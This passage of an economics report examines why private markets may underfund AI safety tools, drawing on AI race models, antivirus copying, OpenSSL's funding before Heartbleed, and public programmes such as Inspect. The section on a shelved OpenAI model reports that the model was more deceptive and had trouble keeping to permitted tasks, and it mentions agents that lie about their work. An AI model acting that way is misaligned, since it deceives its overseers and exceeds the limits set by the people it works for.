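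For the same reason, the level of 5 in the first example may be higher than the level that maximizes the industry's joint profit. If accident costs fall in proportion to 1/*L* and the similarity is 0.5, joint profit is highest at a level of about 3.1. If customers' gains from cheaper products are also counted, the best level rises to about 4.9. That figure still leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers.

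Tsoy's model covers frequent errors that more training data reliably reduces and whose costs fall on the firm using the AI model. It leaves out catastrophic risk. The bargaining problem is plausible because developers sell to many competing firms, but nobody has measured how much a developer's fees rise when its AI model becomes safer.

### Racing to be first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers a more relevant model for catastrophic risks. In it, firms compete to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outdo people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm in reaching AGI. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first, and that a catastrophe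 would affect all of them, whoever caused it (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If the industry's total resources stay the same, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

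An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and an 80% chance that the winner gains 100. If *n* firms have equal chances of winning, each expects 80/*n* − 20. That is a gain of about 7 with three firms, zero with four, and a loss of 4 with five. But if one of the five drops out and the danger stays the same, it expects to lose 20 because it can no longer win, so it does better to stay in.

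This model does not include copying, so protecting safety methods from copiers would not slow the race, and it might do harm. A catastrophe caused by Google would also hurt OpenAI, so OpenAI has a reason to want Google to copy its safety methods. The exceptions are methods that also make Google's models more capable, or that save computing power which Google then uses to speed up development. On this reasoning, a developer should be most secretive about safety work that also improves its products.

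Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that copying can slow developers down when the research being copied makes models more capable. In Gan's scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months. The developers would slow to the same pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, because that research would also advance the others' models.

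Arrow worried that firms would invest too little in research that others could use for free. In Gan's scenario, that reluctance makes the developers safer. In practice, publication is slower and less complete than the model assumes, and it also helps foreign competitors.

In the same scenario, extra spending on safety may achieve fairly little while the race continues. Gan assumes that developers put half of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring all of them to put 25% into safety lowers that chance to 53.6%, while the common rule lowers it to 4.1%. One reason is that safety research has diminishing returns in the model, where four times the computing power makes learning only one and a half times as fast. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

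The effect of the number of competitors depends on the model's setup. In Polborn (2025), an earlier model by a co-author of the AGI paper, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. So the models support the claim that rivalry can reduce safety better than they support any claim about how many developers there should be.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Anthropic shows signs of this pressure. It filed documents in October 2026 to sell its shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from them that the company will not slow its development alone and that it thinks the whole industry would have to slow down.

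### What developers publish and what they keep

AI developers have published a good deal of their safety research, though we would expect them to publish little if they were mainly afraid of copying. In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a way of training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta released free filters, and Anthropic has published two generations of its method for building such filters.

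AI developers have long published their safety work. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and Anthropic published its own variation, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Competitors could read both papers, but the developers kept paying for improvements. This resembles the pattern Bessen and Maskin describe, in which firms build on one another's inventions and the original inventor can benefit from the results.

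Developers keep some things private, such as Anthropic's finished filters. A rival could save time by using the filters, and an attacker could practise against them. Either concern would be reason enough to withhold them. OpenAI and Anthropic can also require redactions in embedded evaluators' reports, which could protect either a safety method or details of how the company trains its models.

Easy copying did not stop developers from doing the research in these examples. But the examples can't show any projects a developer rejected because its rivals would have benefited, since the developer would have no reason to announce them. Mansfield's study of manufacturers also left out abandoned projects.

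The published work also consists largely of filters and training methods that developers need for their own products. Trout's argument is about research whose benefits are further off, where the evidence is less encouraging. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which Trout describes as its only team working on how to control future AI systems more capable than people. He also cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model.

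Trout presents OpenAI's rushed tests and the closing of its superalignment team as effects of the race for customers. For the rushed tests, this explanation seems much better than copying, because the results of testing an OpenAI model are mainly about that model, and Google could not use them to avoid testing its own. The closing of the superalignment team is harder to explain. The team's results might have helped every developer, as in Trout's spillover argument, but closing it also freed people and computing power for more urgent work.

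### Reasons to publish

A developer that kept all its safety research secret might find it harder to hire. Researchers build their careers on work that other people can read, and the best ones can choose between several developers and universities. Secrecy would also protect the developer only partly because, as Arrow pointed out, employees take what they know with them when they leave. The effect on hiring is hard to judge without figures on how many researchers turn down jobs over publication rules.

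Publishing its methods can also improve a developer's reputation with customers and governments, who otherwise have little information to judge it by. Trout notes that business customers struggle to assess the risks of a complicated system that changes quickly. A paper that describes a filter and reports its failures gives them information they can check, although the developer chooses what to include.

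Another reason to share safety work is the chance to influence common standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies plan to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. If such a body adopts a test that OpenAI designed, OpenAI will already know how to pass it while its competitors have to catch up. But OpenAI has to share the test with them to get that advantage.

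Six large AI and chip companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Shared methods should make those audits cheaper and easier to compare. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

Finally, a serious accident at one developer could turn the public and regulators against all developers, as happened to the American nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That gives each developer a reason to help its rivals avoid accidents.

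Anthropic may have more freedom than most companies to act on such reasons. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore defend giving away a method that also helps competitors. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so ordinary shareholders could not easily overrule them. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company is willing to sacrifice for safety.

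These are stronger reasons to publish an existing method than to pay for inventing a new one. A developer might gain some goodwill by publishing a finding that cost $50 million, but it would have started the project only if it expected the goodwill and its own use of the finding to be worth that much. Developers could therefore publish often and still fund too little exploratory research, as Trout claims they do.

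### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

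The racing models predict that a developer in this position will face strong pressure to release its model, and OpenAI resisted that pressure. The decision probably cost the company some income and gave its competitors a little time, though OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also shows that at least some safety tests affect what a developer sells.

Commercial self-interest could explain the decision just as well as concern for the public. A company that lets an AI agent work on its files will not want one that exceeds its instructions or lies about what it has done. These faults resemble the made-up answers in Trout's contrast, because customers would notice them and might leave. A harder test of motive would be a model that customers liked and that failed only an evaluation for some rare catastrophic behaviour.

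Copying gives OpenAI little reason to hold back on testing. Even if a competitor copied its tests, OpenAI would still need them to find the faults in its own model.

### How much developers spend on safety

Developers publish very little about their safety budgets. A recent exception is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which proposes three things for developers to report, including how they divide their computing power. Anthropic says it shared its own numbers so that the public, outside experts and governments can see more of what happens inside AI companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

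Converting that share to dollars requires knowing how much Anthropic spends on research. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. If half of that went to research and development, and the July week was typical, safety work used about $300 million of computing that quarter. If only a fifth did, safety work used about $120 million.

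Either amount is large for a company that sells safety tools. The red-teaming company Alice has raised $280 million in total, and Lakera raised $30 million. Moving a few per cent of one developer's research computing towards safety could therefore matter more than funding several start-ups.

We can't tell from the 6% figure whether Anthropic spends too little, because it covers one week, leaves out salaries, and depends on what the company counts as safety work. As a rough comparison, developers in Gan's scenario use 5% of all their computing power for safety and 50% for capability research, so safety gets about 9% of the two combined. Anthropic's share is lower, but Gan's 5% is an assumption made for a model, not a figure from a real company.

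A shortage of cash does not obviously explain the low share. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, although it has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. Arrow thought that firms avoid research partly because they cannot bear the risk of failure, but a company with this much money could afford many failed safety projects. It may not want to use its limited computing power for safety work, since the same chips could train a more capable model or serve paying customers.

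Anthropic expects its measurements to change if developers agree to slow down together, presumably with more computing power going to safety or less going to making models more capable. Such an agreement would help researchers separate the effect of racing from that of easy copying, because it would weaken the race without making safety methods harder to copy. If the share spent on safety then rose sharply at several developers, racing would be the more likely reason it had been low. If developers slowed down but still neglected the research that their rivals could use most easily, Trout's argument would look much stronger.

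## What does the cybersecurity market show?

Cybersecurity companies faced easy copying long before anyone sold AI guardrails. Antivirus firms adopted one another's discoveries within days, and Windows has included a free antivirus program since 2012. If easy copying were enough to stop private investment, the cybersecurity market should be small.

The cybersecurity market is very large. According to Software Strategies Blog, the market-research firm Gartner expects customers worldwide to spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026 and $276.1 billion in 2027. Gartner's *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales et al., 2025) puts the total for 2029 at $322 billion. Crunchbase, which tracks start-ups, counted about $11.6 billion of venture funding for security companies in 2024. In March 2026, Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a six-year-old cloud-security company (Infosecurity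 Magazine, 2026). That price is more than ten times the total for the eight AI security start-ups on Forrester's list.

Tools for securing AI are still a small part of the cybersecurity market. Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on them will be $2.8 billion in 2026, about 1% of the total, and $4.8 billion in 2027. The category covers software that organisations buy to use AI safely, so it presumably excludes developers' research on their own models.

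All these forecasts predict customer spending, which can be high even when sellers invent too little. The history of antivirus software shows more directly how copying affected sellers.

### Copying a rival's detections

Traditional antivirus programs rely heavily on signatures, which are patterns that identify files known to be harmful. To add a signature, someone has to find a harmful file, work out what it does and choose a pattern that won't also match harmless software. Another company that learns the file is harmful can flag it without doing any of this work.

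Antivirus companies made copying easier by deliberately sharing with each other. Reuters reported in 2015 that harmful programs were multiplying so fast that companies licensed each other's detection engines, swapped samples and sent suspicious files to VirusTotal. This website, which began in 2004 and now belongs to Google, runs a file through dozens of antivirus programs and shows each program's result. Companies that take part receive new samples in return. By 2016 VirusTotal was handling about 1.2 million files a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*.

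In January 2010 the Russian company Kaspersky Lab told journalists about a test of how much its rivals copied its detections. It had made 20 harmless files, set its own scanner to report ten as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were also flagging those ten, according to Kaspersky's own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. A German computer magazine had earlier run the same test with a single file, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it.

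The figure of 14 is a maximum. WeLiveSecurity (2010), the blog of the rival company ESET, noted that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had marked them as merely suspicious. Scanners also use general rules of thumb, which can wrongly flag an unusual file even when the scanner's maker hasn't copied Kaspersky. The ten files that Kaspersky did not flag could have shown how often this happened, but Kaspersky's account gives no results for them.

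Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a similar test, its chief executive Boris Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity (2015). It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at first. A week later about half of the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them. The first seven may have relied on rules of thumb, but the spread over the following week looks much more like copying.

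Sharov described a good antivirus product as two products. Customers buy one and never see the other, which consists of the people, machines and databases that examine incoming files and check that the program leaves harmless ones alone. He said some firms had skipped much of the investment in this second part and still won leading market shares. Arrow's argument would lead us to expect this, though Sharov was complaining about his competitors.

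An antivirus company that copies its rivals' verdicts about which files are malicious also copies their mistakes, and somebody took advantage of this. Two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had spent years planting doctored files so that rivals' programs would disable harmless software on their customers' computers. Kaspersky denied it. But Microsoft found thousands of such files after its antivirus program quarantined ordinary printer code in 2013, and nobody identified who had made them.

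Antivirus companies responded by trusting each other's verdicts less and spending more on checking them. This made copying more expensive, because a company that copies carefully still needs some analysts.

### VirusTotal changes its rules

By 2016, some newer security companies, a few of them worth more than $1 billion, were using other scanners' results from VirusTotal without contributing their own. Older companies, many of them worth less, pressed for a change. In May, VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) announced that companies would have to add their own scanners to VirusTotal's public site to receive other scanners' results through its data service. New scanners would also need a certificate or an independent review.

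SentinelOne lost access even though it said it had been willing to contribute. According to the company, VirusTotal had no way to run its kind of detection. Cylance, which used machine learning to spot harmful files, gave up the verdicts rather than share its technology. Its chief executive told The Christian Science Monitor that if it shared, competitors "would steal all of our convictions", meaning its verdicts that a file was malicious. Fear of copying was clearly real in this market and made some firms secretive, but Cylance had still paid to develop technology that it wanted to protect.

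People in the industry disagreed about the effects. Firstpost's *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016) quotes the head of AV-TEST, a testing firm, as expecting detection scores to drop at companies that lost the verdicts. Cylance's research chief thought the loss might push those companies to invent something of their own. Both could have been right, since Arrow described this same conflict between using knowledge widely and rewarding the people who produce it.

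Under the new rules, contributors could still learn from each other, but companies could no longer use others' contributions without making their own. VirusTotal didn't need patents or courts to enforce this because it could switch off a company's access. Without the companies' research budgets from before and after the change, it is hard to say whether research increased as a result. SentinelOne, at least, survived, and nine years later it bought the AI safety start-up Prompt Security.

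### When Microsoft gave antivirus away

Copied signatures reduced an antivirus company's lead, but Microsoft could threaten its whole product. In 2009 Microsoft gave up OneCare, a paid security package that had not become popular, and on 29 September it launched Security Essentials as a free download (McDougall, 2009, *Microsoft Offers Free Security Essentials*). From Windows 8 onwards, the program came with the operating system (AV-Comparatives, *Microsoft Defender Antivirus*).

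Symantec, the maker of Norton, had the most to lose. *Microsoft Making Waves With Consumer Security Beta* (Leffall, 2009) reports that antivirus products brought in at least $2 billion of its $6.2 billion annual revenue. The head of CoreTrace, a company with a different approach to security, told Leffall that Microsoft had set the value of this kind of protection at zero.

Symantec's results for its consumer business, which was mostly Norton, show how wrong that was. Its fiscal years end around the start of April.

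| Fiscal year | Consumer revenue ($m) | Consumer operating income ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,871 | 860 |
| 2011 | 1,953 | 899 |
| 2012 | 2,104 | 1,013 |
| 2013 | 2,109 | 1,006 |
| 2014 | 2,063 | 928 |
| 2015 | 1,887 | 982 |
| 2016 | 1,670 | 924 |

Revenue rose by 12% between 2010 and 2012, while the free program was a separate download. Symantec's *Form 10-K* (2012) attributes the growth mainly to its premium products. Growth stopped in the year Windows 8 came out, and revenue fell by about a fifth over the next three years.

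The timing suggests that bundling did much more damage than a free download. But Symantec's *10-K* for 2016 gives other reasons for the fall. The company had changed how it renewed subscriptions and had dropped unprofitable deals with shops and computer makers. Exchange rates accounted for $81 million of the $217 million fall in the final year. Microsoft may have indirectly caused some of this, since computer makers need Norton less when Windows already includes antivirus software, but Symantec did not say so.

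Profit held up far better than revenue. Operating income was almost the same in 2016 as in 2014 because Symantec cut its costs, including $141 million of advertising and promotion in 2015 alone. It also cut research on consumer products in 2016, by an amount it did not disclose. Research spending for the whole company rose from $722 million to $812 million and then fell to $748 million over the three years, but mostly because of how Symantec assigned overheads while selling another business. So we can't tell from the accounts whether the free competitor led Symantec to spend less on research.

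In the running example, a seller with a one-year lead had to keep 58% of its 3 a year, or 1.75, after the copy arrived. Symantec kept 79% of its peak consumer revenue. But unlike a guardrail start-up, it had a brand that buyers had known for decades, existing paying subscribers, and shelf space in computer shops.

Symantec then moved into services that Windows did not include. It bought LifeLock, which monitors for identity theft, and the acquisition helped it report flat consumer revenue for fiscal 2017. Its successor, Gen Digital, now sells Norton and Avast alongside identity and financial services. According to Gen Digital's *Gen Crosses $5B in FY26 Revenue with Growth Accelerating to Double-Digits* (2026), $3.3 billion of its $5 billion revenue still came from its "cyber safety" products. It has nearly 500 million users, of whom 79 million, or roughly one in six, pay.

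Gen Digital spent $409 million on research and development that year and $1,228 million on sales and marketing. It evidently competes on its name and range of services at least as much as on detection. Private money kept going into consumer security after Microsoft's product became free, but a good deal of it was spent on finding and keeping customers.

Microsoft also controlled the operating system on which its competitors' programs ran. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder of Kaspersky Lab, complained on his blog that Microsoft had barred other companies' programs from showing their own warnings in the days around a licence's expiry, then quietly switched on its own program when the licence expired. He said this led to far fewer renewals (Kaspersky, 2017). According to Fortune (2017), Windows updates also disabled security programs that Microsoft considered incompatible, and Microsoft gave their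 makers only a week to prepare. Kaspersky Lab complained to competition authorities and withdrew its European complaints in August 2017, after Microsoft had made changes. A patent on Kaspersky Lab's detection methods would not have protected it from these practices.

AI developers may soon put similar pressure on today's security vendors. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes customers moving money from older security software to AI tools, while OpenAI and Anthropic build cyber-defence businesses. The co-founder of Modal said the company was already using the developers' models in place of some of its outside security consultants.

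### How much should a customer spend?

Sellers can earn only what customers will pay for protection. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, worked out how much customers should be willing to pay.

In their model, *v* is the probability of a breach if a firm spends nothing extra, *L* is the loss from a breach, and *z* is the firm's extra spending on security. Spending lowers the probability of a breach to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm chooses *z* to make this as large as possible:

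[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The first part is the reduction in the firm's expected loss, and the second is what the firm paid for that reduction. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by only one dollar.

How soon it reaches that point depends on how well security spending works. One of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb used is

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*

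where higher values of *α* and *β* mean that each dollar achieves more. Suppose a breach would cost a firm $10 million and has a 40% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $4 million. With *z* in millions of dollars and both *α* and *β* equal to 1, the firm does best to spend $1 million. This halves the chance of a breach to 20% and the expected loss to $2 million, for a total cost of $3 million. A second million would reduce the expected loss by only another $0.67 million, so it isn't worth spending.

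The firm in this example spends 25% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for this formula, and for a second one they studied, the best amount is never more than 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss, which here would be $1.47 million. Many firms should spend much less than that. With the second formula, a firm may do best to spend nothing on its most vulnerable data, because protecting it would cost too much.

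The ceiling does not hold for every way that spending might reduce risk. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a case that met Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions and justified spending up to 50% of the expected loss, and with slightly looser assumptions the figure came close to 100%. For example, if every dollar removed $1.05 of expected loss until no risk was left, the firm should spend $3.8 million, or 95% of the expected loss, to remove all $4 million. The ceiling can also fail where small measures achieve nothing and only a complete overhaul works.

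The 37% figure covers buyers' spending on protection but not sellers' spending on inventing better protection, though people sometimes treat it as a guide to how much society should invest in security. The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model buys protection that already exists, and it could follow the rule perfectly even if nobody ever invented any better.

A better product can lead customers to spend less. If an invention raised *α* from 1 to 4 in the example, the firm would spend $0.75 million instead of $1 million, and its total cost would drop from $3 million to $1.75 million. The firm would be $1.25 million better off, while the industry would take in $250,000 less. Low spending on a safety tool could therefore mean that the tool is good and cheap, so evidence of a shortfall in invention has to come from something other than spending.

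### Buyers who can't judge quality

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model knows how well its protection works, but most customers for security products don't. The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can be ruined when buyers can't judge quality. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, applied this argument to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001).

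Anderson and Tyler Moore later explained it with the example of a town where 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, are for sale along with 50 "lemons", bad cars worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $1,500, the average value. The owners of good cars won't sell for that. Once buyers realise that only lemons are left, the price falls to $1,000. A company that makes a better security product is in the same position as the owner of a good car.

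Product reviews, which ought to solve this problem, sometimes made it worse in the antivirus market. Securelist explains that magazines could order either a cheap test on a million files, some of them months old, or an expensive one on a small number of new threats. Most chose the cheap test, which sounded more impressive. Nobody could check a million files by hand, so testers decided which ones were harmful partly by looking at whether other scanners had flagged them. A product that correctly left a harmless file alone could then score lower than one that had copied a rival's mistake.

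Kaspersky and ESET had quarrelled over Kaspersky's test, but Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and Harley of ESET issued a joint statement calling for tests on smaller sets of properly checked files. They wrote that better tests would let companies spend more time on real threats.

Sharov thought customers suffered too, because they did not understand that the products they relied on were only following others. The head of AV-TEST said that some newer companies secretly used older companies' data while advertising themselves as more advanced. Copying was profitable partly because buyers could not tell who had done the original work.

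Benjamin Edelman found stronger statistical evidence in a related market, the seals that websites display to show they can be trusted. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, he reported that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, a leading certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get and was most useful to sites that had reason to worry about their reputation.

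Good antivirus products stayed on the market, unlike the good used cars in Anderson and Moore's town. In 2015, Kaspersky had about 400 million users and was widely respected for its research on government spying programs. A company can build a reputation by publishing discoveries that experts can check, even if most of its customers can't. The lemons problem seems to have reduced the reward for good detection without removing it.

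### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Unlike commercial antivirus software, OpenSSL is free. It is a software library that programs use to encrypt their connections, for example between a customer's browser and a bank. By 2014 a large part of the internet depended on it, and hardly anyone paid for it.

On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL known as Heartbleed. The flaw was in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also states the message's length, which OpenSSL failed to verify. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

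The flaw had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years. Netcraft, an internet-survey company, estimated that it affected about half a million trusted websites. Within days, someone used it to steal the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers from the Canada Revenue Agency.

Steve Marquess, who ran the business side of the OpenSSL foundation, described its finances that same week. Donations typically came to about $2,000 a year. The foundation earned the rest of its income from support contracts and consulting, and had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. Only one person worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. He was angry with the large companies that had built OpenSSL into their products and contributed nothing.

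The consulting contracts did not solve the problem, because customers usually pay for work that meets their own needs. No single customer had much reason to pay for a careful check of old code that everyone used.

Companies pledged money once the damage was public. Later in April, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, about $3.9 million in total. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. The pledges were also meant for other projects, but at an assumed $200,000 per developer, the full $1.3 million a year would have paid for the six people Marquess wanted.

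These companies could easily have paid $100,000 a year before Heartbleed, but most of the benefit would have gone to others. This is a nearly pure public-good problem, and free use did leave important work undone. But that work was maintenance rather than invention, since people had already invented OpenSSL and given it away. A licence fee could have paid for more checking, but it would also have discouraged some websites from encrypting their connections.

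After Heartbleed, Google began to maintain its own version of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL, and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system started another, LibreSSL, so not everyone pooled their efforts. A company as large as Google can afford to maintain its own version, but most of OpenSSL's users could not, and they needed somebody to pay for the original.

### How far the comparison carries over

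A filter against prompt injection resembles an antivirus program in the ways that matter most for sellers. The customer bears much of the damage from an attack. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a competitor that copies a signature or a filter once will soon have to copy again. Sellers can therefore charge for ongoing updates, as Norton has done for decades.

Rules increase demand for security products. Gartner (2025) lists growing regulatory pressure among the reasons for higher spending, along with rising threats. Some rules are private, such as the payment-card companies' security standard, which requires businesses that handle card data to protect their systems against malicious software. A shop that has to meet this standard will buy something, but it may well buy the cheapest product that satisfies the auditor. The standard therefore creates income for sellers without necessarily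 rewarding those with better products.

Insurers could be more demanding, because they lose money when a customer's protection fails. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects examples of insurers enforcing safety codes, auditing their customers and paying for safety research. It also cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win business and encouraging superficial compliance. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm least where an accident hurts a firm's own customers, since the firm already has a commercial reason to avoid it. He sees more potential for insurance to reduce harm from rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, which his proposed insurance law would cover.

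Harm to outsiders is also where the comparison with antivirus software fails. Suppose the breach in the Gordon and Loeb example would cost other people $90 million on top of the firm's own $10 million. The firm still counts only its own loss, so it spends $1 million and leaves a 20% chance of a breach. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend about $5.3 million and reduce the chance to about 6%. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model to include such losses and concluded that private firms will spend too little on security unless something makes them take account of other people's losses.

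For a seller of safety tools, this means that buyers spend less than a fifth of what would be worthwhile for society. Stopping rivals from copying the tool would not bring in the rest. A test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is an extreme case, since nearly all the people it might protect have no dealings with the developer. Such a test is more like OpenSSL than Norton, because very many people relied on OpenSSL but very few had a reason to pay for it.

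## Which ways of paying for shared safety tools have worked?

When too few customers have a reason to pay for a safety tool, governments, donors or groups of firms can pay for it instead. The table lists five ways of doing so.

| Way of paying | Examples | Who pays | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government builds the tool | Inspect | UK taxpayers | Every tester builds the same basic software separately |
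| Grants | Alignment Project, Coefficient Giving | Governments, companies and donors | Nobody can sell the results |
| Industry pools | AI Safety Fund, ROOST | Developers, online platforms and donors | Each firm waits for another to pay |
| Payment for results | SafeBench, a vaccine purchase commitment | Donors and governments | Demand is too small, or funders can't tell who will succeed |
| Required purchase | New York City's hiring audits, a proposed insurance law | Firms that the law covers | Buyers ignore harm to outsiders |

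The table leaves out patents because they reward an inventor by limiting who uses the invention. In the earlier example of Arrow's royalty model, customers would buy 90 units if anyone could use the invention for free, but only 45 at the price that earns the inventor the most. A funder that paid the inventor's research cost of 2,500 and gave the invention away would leave society 750 better off.

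### Inspect, a tool built by a government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. Anyone can use Inspect for free to set up a test, run it on several models and score the answers. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed code. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-made tests.

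The evaluator METR built its own testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its in-house software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the company expected the institute to add features that would take Apollo months to build. Without a shared tool, each evaluator would have paid for much the same programming.

The American government's AI testing centre also uses Inspect Evals for free, although British taxpayers paid for much of it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn that countries may underinvest in safety because they can benefit from what others spend. They also note that a state may gain enough from a public good to pay for it alone. Inspect seems to be an example, since Britain needed the software for its own tests and could share it at little extra cost.

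The institute's funding looks fairly secure. Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million. Spread evenly over four years, that would raise the planned budget by half. Only a small part of the institute's money goes to Inspect.

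The people who maintain Inspect Evals have had much less secure funding. Arcadia Impact, which runs the collection for the institute, had delivered work worth about £110,000 by September 2025. For that autumn it asked for enough money to double its team to the equivalent of three full-time staff, but it got enough for 1.2 because of budget limits and a new tax requirement.

Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal to private donors for $50,000, says the team would likely have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code contributions on schedule. Some tests crashed and others failed without anyone noticing, so users had to repeat the same checks themselves.

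Donors gave the $50,000. One of them, Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. With the donations, the three-month budget came to about £90,000. A full year at that rate would cost £360,000, or 0.6% of the institute's planned annual budget.

At least one programmer who adds features to Inspect has also relied on month-to-month funding. *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* is an appeal to donors for another $10,000 to cover the next month until longer-term funding arrives. OpenSSL had similar trouble getting funding before Heartbleed, because many organisations relied on the software but few thought its upkeep was their job.

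### Grants for research that nobody can sell

The AI Security Institute also leads the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

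The programme received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Two grant holders, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. A developer might find their theory useful, but it is hard to see how anyone could charge for it. Arrow thought private firms would neglect this kind of basic research most.

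The £27 million has been awarded, but the researchers will take time to spend it, so there are few results to judge yet. It is also unclear whether the programme will continue. In February the AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. In a later notice on *The Alignment Project*, it said that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

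Applying for grants also takes researchers' time. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro 2026), a review of studies from roughly the past 20 years, includes a Finnish study which found that application costs made direct research subsidies harmful on balance, while tax credits were beneficial. For the Alignment Project, suppose a first application took a week of work worth £2,000 and a full proposal took another three weeks. All the applications together would then have taken about £2.2 million worth of work, equal to 8% of the money awarded. That seems reasonable for choosing good projects, and a tax credit would do little for a university that pays no tax on profits.

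Private donors can give on a similar scale. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, gave $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research, about as much as the Alignment Project awarded to its 60 projects combined. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year in funding depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public.

If that money arrives, it will be far more than any other programme described here has offered. But nobody has pledged it, and donors whose wealth comes from an AI company may be reluctant to fund research that could harm the company. A fall in AI share prices would also reduce their giving, although it might slow the development of the systems that the research is about.

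### Pools that the industry pays into

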